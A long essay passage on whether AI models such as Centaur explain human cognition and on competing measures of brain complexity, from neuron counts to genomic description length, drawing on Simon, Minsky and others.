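Centaur beat the older models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The second test replaced the original game's spaceships with magic carpets. In the third, the older model did little better than guessing among three machines, because its settings from a two-machine game did not carry over. Centaur also beat Llama, by 19 per cent to 15, on logic questions, a subject missing from Centaur's training.

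The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect, because it could adapt to a person's earlier choices. Psychologists usually adjust a model to each person, but Binz's team gave each older model the same settings for everybody. When the team withheld the earlier choices from Centaur in two experiments, it predicted only about as well as the older models. Much of its advantage may therefore come from adapting to each person during the session.

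### Centaur outside its training

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur with his colleagues and called it "absurd". According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven. When told to respond quickly, it gave reaction times of 1 millisecond. The reaction times matter little, since a program that only writes text has no reaction time to measure. The memory result is more damaging, because the limits of short-term memory shape how people solve problems. Centaur can learn the effects of such limits from people's choices, but nothing in its design imposes them.

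*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) distinguishes predicting a person's next choice from behaving like a person. Suppose that one of two slot machines pays out more often for 50 rounds, and then the other does. A typical player switches a few rounds after the change. A program that always repeats the last choice will predict every round correctly except the one in which the player switches, but it will never switch if it plays by itself.

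Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back to it. It adapted only weakly when the machines changed over, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. Llama without fine-tuning predicted choices less well but switched more naturally. The researchers used a simple learning rule as the standard of comparison rather than real players, so this test is weak evidence about how far Centaur differs from people. In a card-sorting test that Centaur had not trained on, it made many more errors than people did.

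Binz's team had also let Centaur play by itself, with better results. In a game where people explore more when they have more turns left, Centaur averaged 54 points to people's 53 and explored about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues tried the same game and found that the number of turns left did not affect Centaur's choices the way it affects people's. The two teams measured different things, and players can earn similar scores by playing in different ways.

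### Did Centaur take a shortcut?

A network might predict choices from superficial patterns, such as a tendency to alternate, without using the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on four of the tasks where Centaur predicted choices best. They removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to choose the letter J every time. Centaur did worse but still beat the older models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of past choices, Centaur still beat the older models on two.

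They concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The false instruction is poor evidence for this, because the text still showed that the person had often chosen other letters. Anyone asked to predict the next choice would also infer that the person was ignoring the instruction. The result from past choices alone is stronger evidence, because it shows that a model can beat established theories on some tasks without knowing what the task is.

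However, it does not hold for most tasks. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller networks on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the networks kept 84 per cent of their advantage over guessing. When the researchers also replaced what people had seen and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", the networks did worse than guessing, so they had evidently been using that information. The drop may exaggerate how much the networks depended on it, because they had never trained on such odd texts.

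Binz's team has conceded the more basic criticism, that Centaur is not a theory. The NOMIS Foundation's press release *AI that thinks like us* presented Centaur as combining explanation with prediction. But when The New York Times (2025) asked Binz whether it pointed to a new theory of the mind, he replied, "Centaur doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box." He hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories. The team did not respond when Live Science asked about Liu and Ding's findings.

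### Predicting a choice and explaining it

One of the team's own examples shows what an explanation can add. In this experiment, people choose the better of two products after seeing whether each of four experts approves of each one. They know that the experts are right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time. Psychologists had proposed three strategies: count the approvals, give more weight to the better experts, or follow the best expert who prefers one product to the other.

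Binz's team asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe what people were doing. It suggested that they count approvals and use the best expert to break ties. This fitted people's choices better than the three older strategies, but much worse than Centaur did. The team then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the new rule had not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a better expert liked it. So the team replaced the strict rule with a blend of counting and following the best expert:

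$$w = \sigma\,(1,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac18) + (1-\sigma)\,(1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1), \qquad P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(v_A - v_B)}}$$

Here $w$ is the weight of each expert's approval, and a product's value $v$ is the sum of the weights of the experts who approve of it. Each person has their own $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, which measures how much they favour the better experts, and their own $\beta$, which measures how consistently they choose the product with the higher value.

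Suppose that only the best expert approves of product A, and only the second- and third-best approve of B. For someone with a $\sigma$ of 0.5, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.75 + 0.625 = 1.375, so they will usually choose B. For someone with a $\sigma$ of 0.9, B is worth 0.55 + 0.325 = 0.875, so they will usually choose A. If the fourth-best expert also approves of B, B's value for the second person rises to about 1.09, and they should switch to B. An experiment could easily test whether people choose this way.

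The team compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, which gives lower, better scores to models that predict accurately with few adjustable numbers. DeepSeek-R1's rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the blended rule 71.7. The blended rule predicts about as well as Centaur, and it also shows which considerations decide a choice and how two people differ.

The rule does not explain why one person's $\sigma$ is higher than another's. It also does not show that people really add up weights, since someone who sometimes counted approvals and sometimes followed the best expert might make similar choices. The task is also as artificial as a letter puzzle, because the experimenters had already reduced each product to four yes-or-no answers.

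### Using language models to find theories

People had to notice the pattern that led to the blended rule. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025), a language model does this part too. It receives the code of a simple theory and the choices that Centaur predicts but the theory does not, then rewrites the code. After five rounds, the new theories scored 80.7 on average, and the best scored 71.7, as good as the rule that people had found. Many of the new theories gave extra weight to the most reliable expert.

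Other researchers, working without Centaur, have a language model write many short programs, fit each one to records of behaviour, and then have the model improve on the best. Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues used this method in 2025 on people, rats and fruit flies that were learning which choices brought rewards. For each species, the method found a program that predicted behaviour better than the best existing model. These programs are symbolic models in the old sense, since anyone who reads code can see what they do. According to Oh and Gobet, a similar system, GeCCo, matched or beat both Centaur and the best hand-made models on the tasks its designers tried.

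Accurate prediction alone is not enough to find a sensible theory, even among short programs. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, added one component that rejects programs with an implausible structure and another that removes redundant settings. Their system found programs that did about as well as specialised models on three tasks. Without the check on structure, the programs tended to contradict known facts about behaviour.

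*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) models the mistakes people make on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. More than 1,700 people had tried the puzzles. For each wrong answer they gave, a language model changed a few lines of a program that solves the puzzle, and the researchers kept the new program only if it produced exactly the same wrong grid.

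They found such programs for 49 per cent of 7,402 wrong answers. In one puzzle, the correct program tries eight rotations and reflections of a pattern and picks the one that fits the surrounding cells. Some people had only reflected the pattern, and a program that does the same can omit fourteen lines of the correct one. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs for wrong answers were on average 19 per cent shorter than the correct ones. The editing method tends to shorten programs anyway, but it shortened them by only about 5 per cent when the researchers applied it to right answers. People therefore seem to settle for simpler rules than the puzzle requires.

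Newell and Simon analysed each session by hand, whereas LeGris and colleagues modelled thousands of answers automatically. Yet their 49 per cent has the same weakness as the match for Subject 3, because the language model was given each answer before it wrote a program to reproduce it. Most of the wrong answers it could reproduce matched more than one program, and only about 23 per cent came from rules that fitted any of the puzzle's examples. Many people may have found the right rule and then applied it carelessly. LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that their programs describe the rule a person may have applied, not how the person arrived at it. That was also the main gap in Newell and Simon's theory.

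The method also reproduced about half of the errors of several language models, which tended to oversimplify as well. This may mean that people and networks reason alike, or only that the puzzles lead any solver to make certain mistakes.

### Is matching behaviour enough?

In 2024 Iris van Rooij of Radboud University and her colleagues argued, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that behaving like a person does not make a system a theory of the mind. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so matching human behaviour does not show which mechanism people use. Bowers makes the same point with clocks. A digital clock and a clock with hands show the same time, but you can't learn how one works by looking inside the other.

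Van Rooij and colleagues also tried to prove that the match itself will always be limited. They imagined an engineer who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes and wants to build a program that imitates it even slightly better than chance. They showed that no practical method can guarantee this, given a standard assumption in computer science, and concluded that systems which seem humanlike are decoys. But the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objected that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof covers kinds of behaviour that have no patterns a learner could exploit, while human behaviour has many. It therefore adds little support to their first argument, which does not depend on it.

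*Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that Centaur's method could model any behaviour, including behaviour that involves no thinking. A theory of the mind should rule some behaviour out. Binz's team found that Centaur predicts people with 64 per cent accuracy and artificial players with 35 per cent, but this gap reflects the examples Centaur trained on. The same network trained on artificial players would presumably have learned to predict them instead.

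The best argument for predictive networks is that they help theorists find patterns their theories miss. Oh and Gobet treat a network's accuracy as an estimate of how much of people's behaviour is predictable, so a theory that predicts less accurately has left a pattern unexplained. They cite a network trained on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of 4-in-a-row. Researchers used it to find systematic mistakes in a heuristic-search model of how people plan, which they could not see from the moves alone. Another network, trained on about 13,000 choices between gambles, revealed regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed.

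Some researchers want to use networks in place of people in early experiments. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes a cycle in which a model such as Centaur supplies the data and other programs turn the data into theories, with regular checks against real people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories found in Centaur's simulated choices can hold for people too. But the task was similar to ones Centaur had trained on, and the paper recommends using human participants for less familiar tasks.

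These uses do not conflict with van Rooij's main point, because the network only helps to find or test a theory, and people still have to supply or recognise the explanation. A network could become an explanation if researchers worked out the steps it uses to make a choice and then found the same steps in people. They have begun to work out such steps by studying symbol-like mechanisms in language models, but they have not found the same steps in people.

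### The standard that symbolic AI set

Centaur has come closest to the breadth that Newell wanted, although its reach is still limited. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen networks on Psych-101 and tested them on eighteen new experiments. Only three predicted people's behavior better than the best language model in the study without special training on human choices. A network with 0.6 billion weights could match Centaur on familiar experiments, but larger networks did better on new ones.

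Better AI systems will not necessarily be better models of people, because a model of a person should make that person's mistakes rather than always give the right answer. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared many language models on a collection of experiments 3.5 times the size of Psych-101. The training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant consistently made the models worse at predicting what people do.

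So nothing has yet met the standard that symbolic AI failed to meet. Centaur covers many tasks but doesn't explain how people do them. The short programs do explain this, but only for one task at a time, and they don't show what the tasks have in common. Researchers could perhaps find a good short program for every experiment in Psych-101, but they would then have 160 separate theories, much like the situation Newell complained about in 1972.

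## How complex is the brain, and by what measure?

Nobody has found one short theory for all 160 experiments, perhaps because the brain is too complex to have one. People who call the brain enormously complex often cite its number of parts. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) calls it "unfathomably complex" and then adds that it contains about 86 billion neurons. But a grain of table salt contains about $10^{18}$ atoms, and one sentence describes their arrangement: sodium and chlorine alternate in a cubic grid. Complexity can also mean how much computation a brain does, how much it remembers, or how long its shortest full description would be, and these measures give very different answers.

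### Counting the parts

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out how little four brains can establish. The counts ran from 79 to 95 billion, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average is

$$86.1 \pm 3.18 \times \frac{8.1}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 73 \text{ to } 99 \text{ billion}$$

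A later study of five older women used the same method and found an average of between 61 and 73 billion neurons. Goriely could find no clear explanation for the difference.

We would not learn much from a more exact total anyway. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that an African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. But 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a region that helps to coordinate movement, leaving about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. The human cortex, the folded outer layer that people rely on for language and planning, has about 16 billion alone, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

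Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses, and a human brain has at least $10^{14}$ of these. Neurons also come in many types, which researchers distinguish by which genes are active in each cell. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* sorts more than three million cells from three brains into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. For the mouse, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* lists 5,322 clusters. The two teams sampled different numbers of cells and chose how finely to divide them, so the higher count for the mouse doesn't show that its brain is more complex than a person's.

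### How much computation?

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to do everything a brain can do. One of his methods counts the signals that cross synapses. If a brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and a signal reaches each one between once every ten seconds and once a second, then $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second. Carlsmith thought $10^{15}$ was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than $10^{21}$. He consulted more than 30 experts, who disagreed with one another.

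A single high-end AI chip now performs more than $10^{15}$ operations a second. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the speed of moving data between chips, not arithmetic. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with greatly simplified neurons.

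Simplifying neurons may leave out something important. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron from a rat's cortex, millisecond by millisecond. They needed networks of five to eight layers, but when they removed one kind of receptor from the model neuron, a single hidden layer was enough. Many people concluded that each neuron is itself a deep network, and that the brain is therefore far more complex than its number of neurons suggests.

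But the number of layers depends partly on the kind of network. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues imitated the same model neuron with a different design that had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, while the earlier networks had needed millions. Complicated neurons also add much more to the brain's computation than to its description, because a computer has to simulate every neuron separately, while a description has to cover each type only once. Even at 10,000 numbers for each of the 3,313 human subclusters, the description would take about 33 million numbers, far fewer than the number of synapses.

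### How much does a person remember?

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information people keep in long-term memory. He used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, and were tested later. He compared their scores with what they would have scored by guessing. They seemed to retain about two bits a second, whatever the material. Two bits for every waking second of a 70-year life comes to about $3 \times 10^9$ bits. After allowing for forgetting, Landauer arrived at about $10^9$ bits, or 125 megabytes.

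Estimates based on synapses are far higher. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a tiny piece of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, and found that they came in about 26 distinguishable sizes. A synapse that can have any of 26 sizes can store $\log_2 26$, or 4.7, bits. At that rate, $10^{14}$ synapses could store $4.7 \times 10^{14}$ bits, almost half a million times Landauer's figure.

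Both estimates could be right, because Bartol's measures what the synapses could hold and Landauer's measures what people demonstrably learn. A brain may store each memory across many synapses, as the small network with three patterns and four weights did. Landauer's method also counts only what shows up in memory tests, so it probably misses much of the know-how that Dreyfus emphasised, such as how hard to grip an egg.

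Later estimates of what people learn are also fairly modest. Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi calculated in 2019 that an adult's knowledge of English takes up about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes. Word meanings made up nearly all of this, and grammar only about 700 bits. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people take in and act on information at only about 10 bits a second, in tasks from typing to playing video games. Someone who remembered everything taken in at that rate for a century would store about $3 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or 4 gigabytes. These rough figures depend heavily on what the researchers counted as information, but they are all much closer to Landauer's estimate than to Bartol's.

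### The length of a description

The brain's description length, the number of bits in its shortest full specification, is the most useful measure for deciding whether a simple theory could capture it. Something that looks complicated can have a short description. The first billion digits of π look random, but a program of a few hundred characters can print them. A billion coin tosses also look random, but specifying them requires listing every result.

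The description of a mind can be split into two parts. Design complexity is the description length of the mind's initial structure and learning rules. Learned complexity is the description length of what it has acquired from experience. Before training, a large language model has a very short description, because its weights are random and a few pages of code specify its structure and training method. Training makes the description far longer. The brain could also have a fairly simple design and very complicated learned contents.

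The neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared the size of the human genome with the size of the brain's wiring diagram. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, gives the genome about 3 billion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. There are four letters, so each holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about $6 \times 10^9$ bits. A list of the brain's wiring has to identify the neuron on the receiving end of every synapse. Picking one neuron out of $10^{11}$ takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or about 37, bits, so the list needs

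$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

This is about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, make a similar calculation for the cortex alone. In round numbers, they put its wiring at at least $10^{15}$ bits and the genome at $10^9$, a ratio of up to a million.

The genome of the tiny worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify all of the worm's neural wiring. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has about 91,000 entries, and its genome can hold about 200 million bits. Genetically similar worms have largely the same wiring. The human genome is too small for such a table of the human brain. It can hold only rules for wiring, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which would produce a grid of any size. Chance and experience must determine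 the connections that the rules don't specify.

The figure of $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits is therefore the length of a plain list, not the brain's description length. Rules can shorten the list, as Reiter's axioms shortened a list of 200,000 statements to 1,100. Connections that form by chance lengthen the description of one particular brain, but another brain with different chance connections would work just as well, so a description of how brains in general work can leave them out.

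### Networks that work before they learn

Many animals can do complicated things soon after birth. A colt walks within hours, and spiders can hunt straight away. Shuvaev and colleagues wanted to know whether a short set of rules could produce a neural network that works before it has had any training. They started with an ordinary network for recognising handwritten digits, which had 636,010 adjustable numbers and got about 98 per cent of digits right after training. They then compressed it as follows:

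1. They gave every unit a ten-digit binary label. For the units that receive the image, the label recorded the position of a pixel.
2. They built much smaller networks to act as the genome. A small network receives the labels of two units and calculates how strong the connection between them should be. Applying it to every pair of units produces the large network.
3. They trained the large network briefly on digits, trained the small networks to reproduce the resulting connections, and used these to build the large network again. They repeated this cycle 500 times.

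Finally, they tested large networks that came straight from the "genome" and had seen no digits since:

| Numbers in the "genome" | Compression | Digits right before any training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% |
| 1,353 | 470-fold | 91% |
| 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% |

A network with the same connection strengths in a shuffled order did no better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so the unshuffled network's success depended on how the rules arranged the connections.

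The method also worked on harder tasks. After 92-fold compression, a network for recognising objects in colour photographs got 76 per cent right, compared with 89 per cent for the fully trained version. A network that played the video game BeamRider lost little of its skill at about 3,500-fold compression. In a simulation of a running cheetah, ordinary training often produced networks that tumbled along or slid on their backs, because this earned about as much reward as running. Networks that had passed through a "genome" about a fifth of their size ran normally. They also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50 per cent.

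Compression by a factor of 1,000 or even 3,500 is far less than the human cortex would need. The smallest possible "genome" in this method grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks might compress much further, but nobody has shown this for a network the size of a brain. The compressed networks for recognising photographs started out better than untrained ones but then learned no faster. A "genome" for digits slowed learning to recognise clothes, although one for photographs helped with house numbers. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not biologically realistic. It copies what a network learned during its lifetime back into its genome, whereas natural evolution depends on useful mutations arising.

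A later model is somewhat closer to biology. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, Lachi, Huang and colleagues sorted the units of a network into types. For each pair of types, their "genome" holds only the average connection strength and a measure of how much it varies, and chance determines each connection. This worked better than Shuvaev's method at high levels of compression but worse at low ones. A real genome could easily hold this information. With 3,313 types there are about 11 million pairs, and two 8-bit numbers per pair would take about 176 million bits, or 3 per cent of the human genome. Real genomes do not contain such a table, but the calculation shows that $10^{14}$ connections do not by themselves require a long description.

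### Does the genome limit the brain's complexity?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had already drawn a bolder conclusion from the size of the genome, inferring that the brain's initial design is much simpler than its trillions of connections suggest. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he calculated that the genome's 800 million bytes could be compressed to 23 million by removing repetition, since one sequence alone occurs hundreds of thousands of times. By 2010 he had raised this estimate to 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain, and the resulting 25 million bytes equal about a million lines of computer code, according to Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*.

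Kurzweil overestimated how far the genome can be compressed without losing information. Its repeated sequences differ in their details, and even the best programs for compressing DNA shrink it by only about a fifth. But much of the genome seems to have no function that depends on its exact letters. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues at Oxford estimated that natural selection preserves about 8 per cent of it, or about 60 million bytes. Kurzweil's estimate of tens of megabytes is therefore reasonable, though for a different reason from the one he gave.

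The biologist PZ Myers, whose reply Gizmodo published, objected that the design of the brain is not in the genome. He described the genome as "a collection of molecular tools" and held that the brain takes shape through interactions among cells, most of which nobody understands yet. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, added that the information in a seed does not limit the complexity of the process it starts. Similarly, counting the transistors in a processor would not show that all the software it runs is simple.

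The comparison with software doesn't refute Kurzweil. Software reaches the processor from outside, so its equivalent in a brain would be learned complexity, and Kurzweil limited his claim to the brain before it interacts with its environment. Interactions among cells, by contrast, can produce an intricate result without adding to its description length if they follow fixed laws from a given starting point, just as the program for π does not get longer as it prints more digits.

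The neurologist Steven Novella argued that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. In The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), he pointed out that the visual cortex needs light to develop properly, and that the language areas need exposure to language. He is right that this blurs the line between design and learning. But children raised in a desert and children raised in a city both develop normal vision, so the light does not have to carry much specific information. Novella also objected that the brain doesn't simply repeat its modules, since each copy has its own connections to other regions. Myers made a similar point about individual neurons, and added that the genome does not specify the differences between them. If so, the differences come from chance or experience and add nothing to design complexity.

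A complete description of the starting point would have to include more than DNA. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares the genome to the compressed code inside an image-generating network, which is useless without the part of the network that decodes it. An embryo's cells decode the genome, and the first cell, the fertilised egg, already contains the proteins it needs to begin. Mitchell and Cheney note that the previous generation's genome directed the production of those proteins, so the egg may add little information of its own.

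The laws of physics and chemistry are also part of the process, and the genome doesn't have to encode them, just as a cake recipe doesn't have to explain how heat sets an egg. The basic laws are short too, but working out their consequences takes an immense amount of computation. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes proteins fold into, uses about 90 million learned numbers to approximate something that cells do automatically. An engineer could not build a mind just by running the genome as a program. They would have to simulate the chemistry of a growing embryo, or find a different description of what that chemistry achieves, which might be longer or shorter than the genome.

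So Kurzweil was right that the genome puts a rough limit on the brain's design complexity, if we take the chemistry and a working egg cell as given. Myers and Novella were also right that this limit doesn't measure how hard the brain is to understand. The wiring of *C. elegans* can be described in fewer than 100,000 bits, and biologists published most of it in 1986. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues could report only that models based on that wiring now reproduce specific behaviours.

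### One learning procedure or many specialised parts?

If the cortex uses one learning procedure everywhere, specifying its design could take much less information than the genome can hold. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that every area of the cortex performs the same basic operation. On this view, the visual area handles vision only because it receives signals from the eyes. Some anatomical evidence supports this idea. Zador describes the wiring of the visual and auditory areas as quite similar, although each has its peculiarities, and neuroscientists have long suspected that the cortex consists of many copies of one small circuit.

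The best-known evidence comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into a relay that normally carries signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. In 2000 the group reported that the animals' auditory cortex had developed neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, arranged in a map like the one in a normal visual cortex. The researchers also trained ferrets that had been rewired on only one side of the brain to go to one spout when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets usually went to the light spout.

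However, the rewired cortex had a less orderly map than a normal visual cortex, and the ferrets saw less sharply with it. The experiment shows that two sensory areas can learn from each other's signals, which makes a shared learning procedure plausible. It provides less evidence about the areas that people use for language or planning, which ferrets don't have in comparable form.

The cortex also contains only about a fifth of the brain's neurons. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports that the brain stem and the hypothalamus, which control breathing, hunger and other basic functions, have many more types of neuron than the cortex. Some of these older parts of the brain probably contain detailed inherited instructions. Zador gives the example of two closely related species of mice that dig different kinds of burrow. Pups raised by foster mothers of the other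 species still dig their own species' kind of burrow.

In 2024, an international team called FlyWire published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain that shows how specialised a small brain can be. The map contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and the researchers sorted the neurons into more than 8,400 types. Many types in the central brain have just one neuron on each side. Philip Shiu and colleagues then used the map to build a computer model that applied the same simple equations to every neuron. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved when a fly tastes sugar and extends its mouthparts to feed. In this case at least, the wiring mattered more than the complexity of individual neurons.

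Evidence from mice fits better with general rules. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded how tens of thousands of the neurons responded while the mouse watched videos. Neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect to each other, both within and between brain areas. Many of the neurons that suppress the activity of others targeted particular types of cell. A rule that neurons connect to others with similar responses is short, but the wiring it produces depends on what the animal has seen.

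Nobody has a complete map of a mammal's brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of mapping a neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for *C. elegans* to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. Most maps also leave out the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is still unclear which biological details a faithful model needs, so even a complete map would not show how much of the brain's detail matters.

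The figures for the fly and for people suggest that brains grew larger mainly by adding more neurons of each type. A fly has about 16 neurons per type, while a person has about 26 million for each of the 3,313 subclusters. The comparison is loose because the fly researchers sorted neurons mainly by shape and wiring, while the human survey sorted cells by gene activity, but different sorting methods could hardly explain a more than millionfold difference. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, but the human genome is only about 20 times as long. Most of the extra neurons must therefore come from reusing the same instructions, and much of the difference between copies must come from chance and experience.

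## Does the failure show that the brain is enormously complex?

The history of symbolic AI seems to offer a quicker way to judge the brain's complexity than counting neurons or genes. Able researchers spent thirty years trying to capture thought in programs of modest size and failed, so one could infer that thought must be much more complicated than they supposed. This inference is tempting partly because a founder of the field had plainly claimed the opposite.

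### Simon's ant

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his 1969 book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Herbert Simon describes an ant crossing a beach on its way home. It climbs a steep dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Its path looks irregular and is hard to describe, but Simon thought the irregularity came from the beach. An ant that followed just two rules, climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round anything in its way, would walk straight across smooth sand but make forty detours round forty pebbles. The path with detours takes much longer to describe, although the ant's rules are the same.

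Simon then replaced "ant" with "man". "A man, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple", he wrote, and most of the apparent complexity of people's behaviour comes from their surroundings. He limited his discussion to thinking, although he believed that the claim held for the whole person, and he preferred to count what people have stored in memory as part of their environment. He argued that only a few fixed properties of the mind limit how people think, and that people learn everything else.

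With the second restriction, Simon's claim is only that people have low design complexity, and their learned complexity can be as high as anyone likes. This is surprisingly close to Sutton's view in "The Bitter Lesson", which also traces the complexity of minds to the outside world. The two differed over how a program should get its knowledge, since Simon and his colleagues wrote most of it by hand. The failure of hand-written programs therefore does not refute Simon's claim about people.

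The ant example has a different weakness. If the beach determines the path, a far more complicated animal of the same size might take the same path. So the example shows that complicated behaviour doesn't require a complicated mechanism, but it doesn't show that the ant's mechanism is simple. Simon and Newell had encountered this problem with puzzles, because people who adapt well to a task reveal little about how their minds work.

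Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought Simon's step from ants to people was absurd. In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, Weizenbaum (1975) objected that Simon had dismissed a person's whole inner life "with a single stroke of the pen". He also complained that Simon's evidence came from laboratory tasks, such as letter puzzles and memorising lists, rather than from studying people who were grieving or had had a profound religious experience. He compared Simon to the drunkard who looks for his lost keys under a lamppost because the light is better there.

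The first objection is not quite fair, because Weizenbaum quoted Simon's belief about the whole person but left out the rest of the sentence, in which Simon limits the discussion to thinking. The objection about evidence is stronger, because a simple mechanism is most likely to succeed on tasks with a clear goal and few possible moves. But evidence from grief would not settle the matter. How people grieve depends on years shared with someone, which Simon would have counted as memory. He could say the same about almost any complicated behaviour, so his hypothesis is hard to test until somebody specifies the simple mechanism and shows it acquiring the memories.

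### Minds with many parts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drew the opposite lesson from AI's history in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He blamed the field's failures mainly on "the search for a single essence of intelligence", which he called physics envy. Physicists have found short equations behind many complicated phenomena, and he thought AI researchers hoped to do the same for the mind. One group would try to explain intelligence by logic and another by parallel processing, and each would drop its idea when it failed to explain everything. Lenat's Eurisko, for example, could revise its own rules of thumb. This ability might have been useful in many later programs, but researchers treated Eurisko as a failed theory, and hardly anyone reused its methods.

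Yudkowsky argued that evolution builds things differently from the way physicists explain them. As an organism evolves, its new parts come to depend on older ones, until the parts work only together. For example, an animal needs a heart to chase prey, even though the heart itself doesn't do the chasing. He thought the parts of a mind depend on one another in the same way.

He also had an explanation for why researchers would overlook most of these parts. Imagine that an eye needs five components, each of which depends on a separate gene, and that one person in five has each gene. Only

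$$\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{3{,}125}$$

of the population would then have a working eye. Complicated organs can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone has nearly all the parts. People notice the small differences that remain, such as who is better at algebra, and take the shared machinery for granted. They can't observe it by introspection either. We remember a birthday party, but not how the brain stored the memory.

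Marvin Minsky had come to a similar view in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. "The trick is that there is no trick", he wrote in a section called *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*. He proposed that a mind consists of many simple processes, or agents, organised into agencies that compete with and overrule one another. *Examining the Society of Mind* points out that he was not looking for a single method of inference or all-purpose way to represent knowledge. No single method has to be reliable, because a person can switch to another when one fails. Someone who has lost their keys can retrace their steps, try to picture where they last saw them, or ask someone else.

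In another section, *Uncommon Sense*, Minsky explained why programs could do grown-up things before they could do childish ones. One program solved hard logic problems in 1956, and another solved college calculus problems in 1961. Neither contained more than about a hundred facts, and most of those were alike. Robots could not see and move well enough to stack children's blocks until the 1970s. A child building a house of blocks uses knowledge of shape, colour, space, time, support and balance. Minsky thought each kind of knowledge needs its own representation, and skills for using it. On this view, a lawyer can learn a hundred more cases fairly easily, but someone learning a little law, medicine, architecture and music has to start again with each subject.

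### Marr's warning

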